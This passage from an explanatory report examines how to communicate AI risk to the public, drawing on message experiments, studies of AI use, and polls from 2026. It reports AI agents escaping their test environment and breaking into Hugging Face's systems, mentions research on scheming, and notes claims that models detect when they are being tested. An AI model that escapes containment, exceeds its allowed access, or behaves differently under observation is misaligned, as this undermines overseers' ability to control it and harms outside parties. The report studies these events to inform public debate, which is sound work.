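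Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so many were willing to do something, though signing a petition during a survey is a much smaller step than going to a meeting. The figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. Even a breakdown by harm could miss a real difference. If each person read about one harm and the groups were equal in size, each group had about 315 people. With roughly a quarter of people signing, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more between two groups.

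The lab's funding is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. In a proposal on Manifund, a funding website, the lab lists Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. According to Waging Nonviolence, that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The fund has an obvious interest in the finding that environmental harm works best. However, the lab has also raised money for work on AI safety, and campaigners in that field probably didn't want extinction to come last.

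#### Anger, nearness and concern for others

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, three things turned concern into action in the lab's experiment: anger, harm that is happening now, and concern for other people, especially those the reader feels responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Anger needs a target, and a company that wants to draw a town's water is an easier target than a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the link between anger and willingness to act is a correlation, and someone who has already decided to sign a petition may describe what they feel as anger. Research on other subjects partly supports the link. Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) found that anger had a much stronger influence than fear on people's views about policy. But *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, which tested 17 interventions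 on 31,324 Americans, found that anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety and hope all predicted engagement. The interventions that most increased climate advocacy aroused both negative and positive feelings. A speaker who tries only to make people angry may therefore neglect other feelings that lead people to act.

The importance of present harm may explain why the environment did so well. A proposed data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, and a local official can refuse them. People who object know whom to write to. In Seattle, they sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant.

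The same harm can seem remote to people who don't live near a building site. Participants in Australian focus groups knew that AI uses a lot of electricity and water but mostly saw this as distant and abstract, according to ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs*. The street interviewer who travelled from Chicago to Berkeley also found that people dropped their worry about water quite readily. So the lab's result may depend on how closely its text tied the damage to a particular place.

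Both studies also took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026. Extinction is still a forecast, but a speaker can now connect it to these real events.

### Why the studies disagree about jobs

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Seismic didn't test environmental harm, so jobs could rank first among the harms it tested and still rank below the environment if that were included. Both studies put jobs well ahead of extinction. The remaining question is why jobs led everything Seismic tested but scored only a little over half as much as the environment in Britain.

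The findings may differ partly because the studies used different questions. Seismic's respondents judged messages, and a person can find a message about jobs compelling without intending to act on it. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could still pick a jobs message as the best of four, but might well not sign a petition.

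Other results show the same gap between worrying and acting. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet relationships did worse than jobs on the British index. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People mention jobs most when nobody prompts them. The public's main worry about AI could therefore be weapons, jobs or the environment, depending on what a researcher asks.

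The countries differ too. Seismic's researchers think inflation and living costs made American respondents especially sensitive to unemployment, and note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. Nobody has given the same messages and questions to people in both countries, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to country.

Findings about children are harder to compare. Seismic's messages about them did consistently well, and people without children ranked the theme second. In the British experiment, damage to relationships scored 38, but this doesn't contradict Seismic's result because the experiment didn't specifically cover children and AI companions.

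### Three explanations for why extinction does badly

Seismic's researchers give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings about extinction. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of their own mortality make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets readers' attention but then makes most of them dismiss the idea.

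This is plausible, but some of Seismic's own evidence doesn't fit it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both involve mass death. Seismic also notes that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge in internet searches, though suicide is a stark reminder of mortality too. And more than a hundred British lawmakers have signed a statement that mentions extinction. A simpler possibility is that many people think extinction is very unlikely, and so have little anxiety to defend themselves against.

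The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every three months, after two years it will be 256 times its starting level. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added each quarter will expect only nine times. Well-educated people make this mistake even when they know about it. A scenario in which AI improves itself and overtakes humanity within a few years may therefore feel unreal, however carefully it is worked out.

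That would make people doubt the timing more than the danger. A person can think superintelligence is fifty years away and still believe it would be catastrophic. It also applies only to speakers who rely on a fast timeline, and the four-step argument doesn't require one.

The third reason is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films provide a substitute, but Seismic's researchers worry that they make the danger look like a story about supervillains. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a related but separate barrier, which is that extinction leaves no victim to rescue and no part for the listener to play. This explanation better fits the British finding about concern for others. It also fits the appeal of children's safety to people without children, which is hard to explain if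 people respond mainly to what affects them personally.

The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites it as having mobilised the public, but argues that nuclear war wasn't abstract to its viewers, because many could remember the Second World War and all had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This answers the objection about personal reference but doesn't help with the first explanation, because the film is full of death and people watched it anyway.

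Neither study tests any of the three explanations. Seismic's researchers acknowledge that they took these theories from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI. Messages about extinction and jobs differ in many ways at once, including how likely they sound and how much they leave unexplained. To test the first explanation, a researcher could instead give people two versions of the same story about losing control of AI, one ending in extinction and the other in permanent powerlessness. The closest existing evidence concerns the third explanation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which a single identifiable victim raised concern more than statistics did. But the victim was not the reader, and the experiment measured concern rather than action.

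### Should a campaign start with near-term harms?

Seismic and the technology founder both conclude that if people act on concerns about jobs, children or the environment, a campaign should begin with those concerns. Both think the resulting pressure can produce rules that also guard against catastrophe.

Most people say they want AI regulated, but when Seismic asked them to name important problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Lobbyists and officials largely decide issues that voters ignore, whereas politicians have more reason to act when an issue could lose them votes. If harm to teenagers from chatbots leads a government to create a regulator that can demand safety tests and independent audits before release, the same powers can be used to check whether a system would evade human control. Seismic compares AI with environmental policy, in which separate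 worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

The founder cites the case of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death, and her father campaigned about how Instagram had pushed that content to her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the problem that prompted it, and ministers have kept adding to it.

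Some of the other evidence for this strategy is weaker than it sounds. The founder contrasts PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. The London protesters also had concerns besides extinction. Transformer found artists there who were worried about their livelihoods, and many people who brought up data centres and water.

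The founder also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites Seismic's survey as evidence that such concern was holding steady at around 60%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure helps much in judging whether warnings of catastrophe have backfired.

#### Winning the wrong thing

The case against starting with near-term harms is that a campaign may win its demands without reducing the risk from AGI. In Uruguay, campaigners objected that a Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google agreed to make the project smaller and cool it without water, and the project went ahead. That was a success for people worried about water, but it did nothing about the risk from whatever AI systems the data centre would run. Campaigners who cared mainly about that risk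 would have had to start again with a public that thought the problem was solved.

Seismic's researchers expect that some campaigns will end in age limits for chatbots or other measures that calm the public without giving regulators lasting power, and that industry may respond by calling the whole subject a moral panic. They conclude that campaigning on near-term harms is necessary but not sufficient, and that campaigners must keep connecting each harm to the need for broader rules. The founder says the least proven part of the case is the claim that narrow rules would also help protect against catastrophe.

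Data centres are a partial exception, because slowing their construction also slows the growth of computing power, which Soares wants governments to control. A national moratorium might therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe whatever people's reasons for supporting it. Blocking one site probably wouldn't, since the company can build elsewhere. Ireland's grid operator paused new data centre connections around Dublin because it feared blackouts, and the pause lapsed in December 2025 without voters having a say.

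#### Bait

A speaker who thinks AI's water use is a minor problem, but leads with it because it tested well, is misleading the audience. If listeners find out, they have good reason to distrust what the speaker says about extinction too. García Martínez avoids this risk by making the same claims to every lawmaker. A public campaign would find it even harder than she would to keep two messages separate.

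A speaker can honestly start with a near-term harm. Someone can sincerely want to protect children from manipulative chatbots and also fear extinction, and can say so. A useful test is whether the speaker would still support the near-term measure if it did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If not, the speaker is using the listener's worry to draw them into a different cause.

The organisers of the London march got round the problem by letting people disagree in public. PauseAI worked with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and the speakers ranged from campaigners against extinction to an academic who talked almost entirely about corporate power. Nobody had to pretend to share the others' main concern, because their only joint demand was to slow down. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen, though tiny compared with protests for other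 causes. A coalition like this avoids the charge of bait, but it may find it harder to agree once a government offers to meet only some of its members' demands.

### Does concern carry over?

Seismic's strategy depends on people, or at least policies, moving from the near-term harm to the larger one. There is little evidence on whether people do. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe don't crowd out concern about immediate harms, but that doesn't show whether concern about immediate harms leads people to take catastrophe seriously.

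Engagious came closest to testing that. Its researchers expected a script opening with people's current worries about AI to be credible enough to introduce catastrophic risks. In the July focus groups it wasn't, at least for conservatives, and catastrophe became plausible only in August, when the script included the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that listing present harms isn't enough to make extinction believable, and that listeners need an example resembling the larger danger. But both scripts began with present harms, so the focus groups can't show whether the incident would have worked as well without them.

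Seismic's data on internet searches offer weak evidence that concern about one AI harm carries over to others. When searches about AI and suicide surged in August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" also rose, from a very low level, as did searches for "AI regulation". Some people may have read about a death and then wondered what else AI could do, or news stories about one danger may have mentioned the other.

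In Seismic's focus groups, some well-educated people who were worried about their jobs also described AI as part of a wider loss of control. They were complaining about rich people and technology companies making decisions for everyone else. The same ambiguity about who is losing control, and to whom, troubled the canvasser's critic in New York. It would be a mistake to take the participants' complaint as agreement about AGI risk, but a speaker could start from it and ask what happens if the companies lose control as well.

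Support seems more likely to carry over between policies. In July, Engagious found that people supported all six measures it proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but receptive to these specific steps, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Campaigners who want only these measures may not need to persuade anyone about extinction, but those who want to stop superintelligence altogether still do, because people worried about jobs or water have no reason to ban a machine they don't expect anyone to build.

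## Showing what AI can do, and what using it does to opinion

Some people don't expect anyone to build superintelligence because the AI they have tried didn't impress them. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", and she heard similar views fairly often. ChatGPT could surprise lawmakers by writing a speech in their own style, but she didn't think even that gave them a sense of what AGI would mean. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut understanding than any polished pitch.

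The staffer's reasoning works for most products, since next year's car will be much like this year's, but it works badly for AI because the abilities of the best systems change within months and many people have never used those systems.

### The AI people know

Experience with AI still varies widely. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half of American adults had never used a chatbot as of February. Six in ten of those non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and only 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year. When asked about AI, people most often thought of chatbots first, while about one in ten thought of robots or science fiction.

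Educated listeners are more likely than others to have used AI. By November 2025, 78% of Americans with a bachelor's degree used it at least occasionally in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those with a high school education or less, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). But educated listeners may not have used a good system. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that people who had tried free or old models were talking past those who used the newest agents for professional work, The Decoder reported. ChatGPT's free voice mode could fail at a simple question while OpenAI's paid coding agent reorganised an entire codebase by itself. Willison (2026), a software developer, added that people expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one, but the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model.

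So a listener who says AI is useless may be accurately describing the system they used. Before arguing, a speaker can ask which system it was and when they used it.

Polls give different impressions of how capable people think AI is. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, although fewer now thought it worse at driving or giving medical advice. But when YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 13 public figures and themselves, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more people rated above AI than below it. Some of the public figures were politicians, and respondents may have rated them low as an insult. People can also think AI is smarter than a politician and still not want it to make a medical diagnosis.

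It is harder to tell whether lay people know about AI's results in mathematics. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The news reached a general audience through American public radio (Brumfiel, 2026, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*). But someone who has never heard of the hypothesis can't judge how hard it was to prove. The Hugging Face break-in is a much easier story to follow, and most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it a month after it happened.

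Speakers' knowledge of AI can also go out of date. On 12 August, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. Anyone who used that article as an example of what AI can't do would have been wrong by the end of November.

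### Half an hour with ChatGPT

A poor chatbot may make the danger seem absurd, and the best evidence suggests that using a good one also makes it less believable. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment from July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

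Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like themselves or in general. It also made them 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it. If about half of each group would otherwise have agreed, chance alone could shift the difference by about 6 points either way, so the drop was probably real but may have been small. On average, using ChatGPT didn't make people more afraid that AI or a more technically skilled person would take their job.

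Average job fears were unchanged, but the results differed between women and men. Among women, 13% of those who worked without ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone better with technology, compared with 7% of those who used it. Among men, 8% had this fear without ChatGPT and 10% with it. People who used ChatGPT also supported government retraining more strongly, and Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected AI to help them but disrupt other people's lives.

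The participants used a 2023 chatbot in a session that typically lasted 28 minutes, and the researchers questioned them right afterwards. An agent that can do a day of somebody's work might affect people differently. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and more companies adopt it.

A laboratory experiment had a similar result to the British one. Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, had participants spend three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, especially when the researchers guided them to explore what it could do instead of using it for a practical purpose. Guided exploration also encouraged faith in technology to solve the world's major problems, including uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. A speaker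 who gives a sceptical friend a chatbot and suggests things to try may likewise convince the friend that AI is powerful, but also make them keen to see more of it.

### Whether heavy users worry more

Surveys show a similar pattern among people who chose how much to use AI. In Gallup's *AI*, a 2025 survey, 71% of people who used generative AI daily thought AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use well. Only 35% of those who never used it agreed. Most of the others thought it was very different from earlier technologies and threatened to harm people. NORC found that 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it.

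But people who like AI overall can still worry about particular harms, as Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows with a survey of 1,320 Americans from June and July. The first four rows of the table give the share who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

| View of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for the United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
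| Bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Government has done too little to regulate it | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country, but they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy, and most also wanted more regulation. A speaker can therefore still expect to share some concerns with an enthusiast. The survey didn't ask about extinction or loss of control.

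These surveys can't show that using AI makes people like it, since people who like it are more likely to use it. A good first experience might also lead people both to use AI and to like it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which users recalled a good experience with generative AI far more often than non-users did. The British experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who used ChatGPT.

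Gallup suggested in 2025 that acceptance of AI might grow as more people used it. A year later, more Americans considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, but the share who thought it did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39%. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people and are more negative about AI's effects. In Switzerland, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that the share who considered AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% before ChatGPT's release to 30% afterwards. Using AI could still have made individuals more positive while news about jobs, data centres and accidents made the public as a whole more negative.

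#### When use does go with fear

The main exception concerns people's own jobs. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers who used AI in their jobs put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. The estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation.

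The more fearful workers were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people see AI as help when it drafts text for them, but as a replacement when they watch it do the central part of their job. This could explain why the British participants, who had used ChatGPT to edit an email and make sense of some texts, weren't alarmed.

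The causation could also run the other way, because workers who fear for their jobs may use AI more to keep up. And Annenberg's survey from February and March 2026 doesn't show the same pattern. Among respondents who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

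Hartley and colleagues' explanation implies that a speaker should demonstrate AI on work the listener knows well. A lawyer can judge how well an agent finds the flaw in a contract, but few lawyers can judge a proof about prime numbers. Even from the contract demonstration, though, the lawyer learns only that AI might take over legal work, and gets no reason to think that people could lose control of AI.

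### Saying that it is coming soon

A speaker can also describe what AI will soon be able to do. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether people worry more when the predicted date is closer. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 Americans to a control group or to one of three texts describing expert predictions that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each text gave a different date for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060.

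UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing their jobs, or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three texts participants read raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but didn't change which policies people wanted. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because readers found a distant date more believable.

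If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Menon and Zhang would therefore probably have noticed a large effect of shorter timelines but could have missed a small one. The texts were also about jobs, and a forecast that AI will escape human control might affect readers differently. Still, the result is a reason for speakers who can choose not to insist on a date, because saying "It could happen within three years" gives listeners an unnecessary extra claim to doubt.

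Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people expect dangerous systems sooner. In Sweden, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the relationship was weak, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025).

Progress in AI has not by itself steadily raised concern in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and June 2026, although AI systems became far more capable in between.

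### Why powerful doesn't mean dangerous

A demonstration of capability supports only the first step of the argument, so by itself it may do little to raise a listener's overall estimate of the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build AI capable enough to threaten humanity, a 10% chance that such a system would have seriously harmful aims, and a 20% chance that people would then fail to stop it. The overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If a demonstration raised the first figure to 100%, the overall estimate would rise only to 2%.

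Suppose the speaker now shows this listener an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon, and the listener becomes certain that someone will build such an AI. The overall estimate only doubles, to 2%. But the agent also did exactly what its user asked, which may make harmful aims seem less likely. If the listener's probability of harmful aims falls from 10% to 4%, the overall estimate becomes 1 × 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.8%, lower than before the demonstration. Something similar may have happened to the British participants, who found ChatGPT useful and became less inclined to see AI as a threat to humanity.

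Capability matters much more for someone like the staffer with the chicken recipes. If that person thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone will build such a powerful AI, and the other two numbers stay the same, their overall estimate is 0.02%. Raising the 1% to 50% makes that estimate 50 times higher. So a demonstration makes sense when a listener thinks AI is feeble, but may be counterproductive when the listener is already impressed.

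Listeners are particularly likely to hear an AI scientific breakthrough as good news. Annenberg asked Americans about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. Among heavy users, 72% expected a positive effect. A speaker who says that AI has solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for over 150 years wants the listener to wonder who could control such a system, but the listener may well think of cures for cancer instead.

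That reaction is reasonable, and the speaker shouldn't treat it as a misunderstanding. The same ability that could help a system find a cure could also help it get around its safeguards. A mathematical proof may even reassure people about control, because mathematicians can check each step, often with a computer, without trusting whoever wrote it. Most of what agents do is harder to check. For example, nobody has an equivalent procedure for deciding whether an agent that ran a company's accounts for a month did only what its owner wanted.

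A more basic obstacle is the belief that AI only follows orders. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 41.5% of Americans in July 2026 at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". For someone who believes this, a more powerful AI just gives more power to whoever uses it. They may worry about criminals or dictators, but a better demonstration won't make them worry about loss of control. Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. In April 2026, YouGov found that 41% of daily users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the kind of system behind chatbots, compared with 34% of all Americans. Knowing an abbreviation is a crude test of understanding, but the small gap suggests a speaker still has to explain training to people who use AI every day.

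### A real break-in as an example

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This example covers more of the argument than any demonstration of usefulness, and a speaker can give it in one sentence. The agents were capable enough to break into another company's systems, did something their operators hadn't intended, and got past the barriers meant to contain them. The speaker doesn't have to define intelligence or claim that the agents wanted anything, because the example is about what they did.

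The July incident also directly contradicts the belief that AI can only do what people tell it to do. García Martínez's examples in 2025 came largely from research, including the Apollo Research experiments on scheming, and she found that concrete examples of worrying behaviour only partly helped lawmakers. A listener could dismiss an experiment by saying the researchers had set it up to get that result. The July agents were also in a test, but they broke into the systems of a company outside it. That may help explain why the incident had such an effect on Engagious's August focus groups, although other parts of the script had changed too.

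An educated listener can accept every fact about the break-in and still not be very worried. They might say that hackers break into companies every week. The speaker can answer that people choose the targets in those cases, whereas nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Two better objections are that companies run tests to discover such faults, and that people did find out what had happened. The speaker can reply that a test is supposed to contain any fault it reveals, but should admit that people learned of the failure while they could still do something about it.

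The break-in is strong evidence against the belief that AI never acts outside its instructions, or that companies can already contain their agents reliably. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will eventually lose control for good. Someone who expects engineers to master the problem after a few accidents would have predicted accidents like this one, and so would someone who expects them to fail. The listener needs to know whether methods of control are improving as fast as the systems to choose between those forecasts, and a single incident can't show that.

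The incident is even weaker evidence of extinction risk. The speaker would still have to explain how a more capable system could go from breaking into a company's computers to killing everyone, and why nobody would stop it on the way. Presenting the incident as proof that AI will kill everyone invites the reply that nobody died. It is safer to use it to show that AI agents can do serious things nobody intended, and then ask what would have to go right for people to catch a much more capable system in time.

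## Insiders' warnings, an advertising campaign and the polls of autumn 2026

Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, some of the people who build AI systems said publicly that they were afraid of them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

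Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He said private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. He also wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

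The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

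These claims are easy to confuse. Coxon described what other people believe could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the period to 2036. Christiano gave the shortest deadline, but for a takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone. A speaker who says that insiders expect AI to kill us all by 2030 has combined the worst outcome from one warning with the date from another and changed "could" to "will".

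Coxon's own story changed in the retelling too. Fortune's headline for Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he quit over what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried that competition would make it do so later, for example by skipping steps in the oversight process. He didn't claim to have uncovered misconduct at Anthropic, but he is a useful witness to how people in these companies think and what their systems can do. For instance, he said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this is a daily fact of the work.

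Mills counted over 115 million views of his post. Views aren't the same as people, and many of the viewers won't have been American, but few explanations of AI risk can have had a larger audience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. MIRI noted that over a thousand employees also called for a possible slowdown.

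### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about the end of humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. The suspicion was more plausible in September because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market. Investors who hear that a company's product might overpower the human race may conclude that it will sell. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company, so speaking openly about the danger could help its reputation.

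Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His reply is strong but incomplete, because he still has shares in OpenAI. But he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, and those shares would probably be worth less if a government acted on his warning.

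The objection fits Hubinger better, because Anthropic still employs him. But telling prospective shareholders that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is a poor way to attract their investment. This admission is also more useful for explaining AGI risk than his 10% figure, because he leads the work and is in a good position to know whether a plan exists. The 10% is his personal estimate of the probability of extinction, which nobody is in a good position to know.

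A speaker can also point to academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who gave similar warnings years before the listings. This answers the charge that only people with a product to sell are worried, but it won't satisfy those of Trötzmüller's sceptics who thought researchers gain from the alarm too. Arguments about motives can go on indefinitely and settle little, because people can be right or wrong about the danger whether or not they are sincere.

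Most of the public doesn't seem to share the suspicion. In a poll for Politico, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of humanity's death genuinely believe it, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust the heads of AI companies but believe their fear is real. A speaker who quotes Amodei or Altman to these people should present the quotation as an admission, since they won't accept it as advice.

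### What the polls asked

The Politico poll was one of several run within three weeks of Coxon's post. Public First, a London firm, conducted it online with 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September. Asked how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said it was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent.

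So 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's 10% might choose "moderate" or "significant", and so might someone who thinks the chance is 2% and considers that far too high. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, because a person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development to slow down but not to stop. Quinnipiac University's poll, released on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves. Misuse came first even after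 a summer of news about rogue agents, as it had among the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024.

The Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

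Only one of the September polls is known to have defined superintelligence for its respondents. At the end of the month, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette told 1,000 registered voters that the term meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

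Several pollsters also asked whether AI development should slow down or stop. The table includes two more polls, one from a year earlier by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, and one from November by Blue Rose Research.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Supports an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
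| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | AI is good enough, so pause development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September 2026 | Opposes companies building superintelligence | 58% |
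| Blue Rose Research | November 2026 | Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

The apparent fall in support for a pause, from nearly two-thirds to 48% during the year of the loudest warnings, more likely reflects differences in the questions than a change in opinion. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until AI is safe, which is easy to support because few people want unsafe AI. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development for the sake of large benefits, which 31% preferred. Quinnipiac University offered four options, and 47% chose the milder option of slowing down. Without it, many of them would presumably have had to choose between stopping and carrying on.

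Two accounts of Seismic's findings on loss of control conflict. One gives a fall from 67% to 36%, and the other a steady 60% or so. The autumn polls can't show which is right either, because none of them repeats Seismic's question. Bryson Gillette's 61% is close to the steady figure, but its voters were predicting what would happen if someone built superintelligence, which they could do without expecting it ever to be built. AP-NORC's eight in ten were saying what the government should do. The polls do make it hard to believe that the American public has lost interest in the subject.

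### Objecting to success

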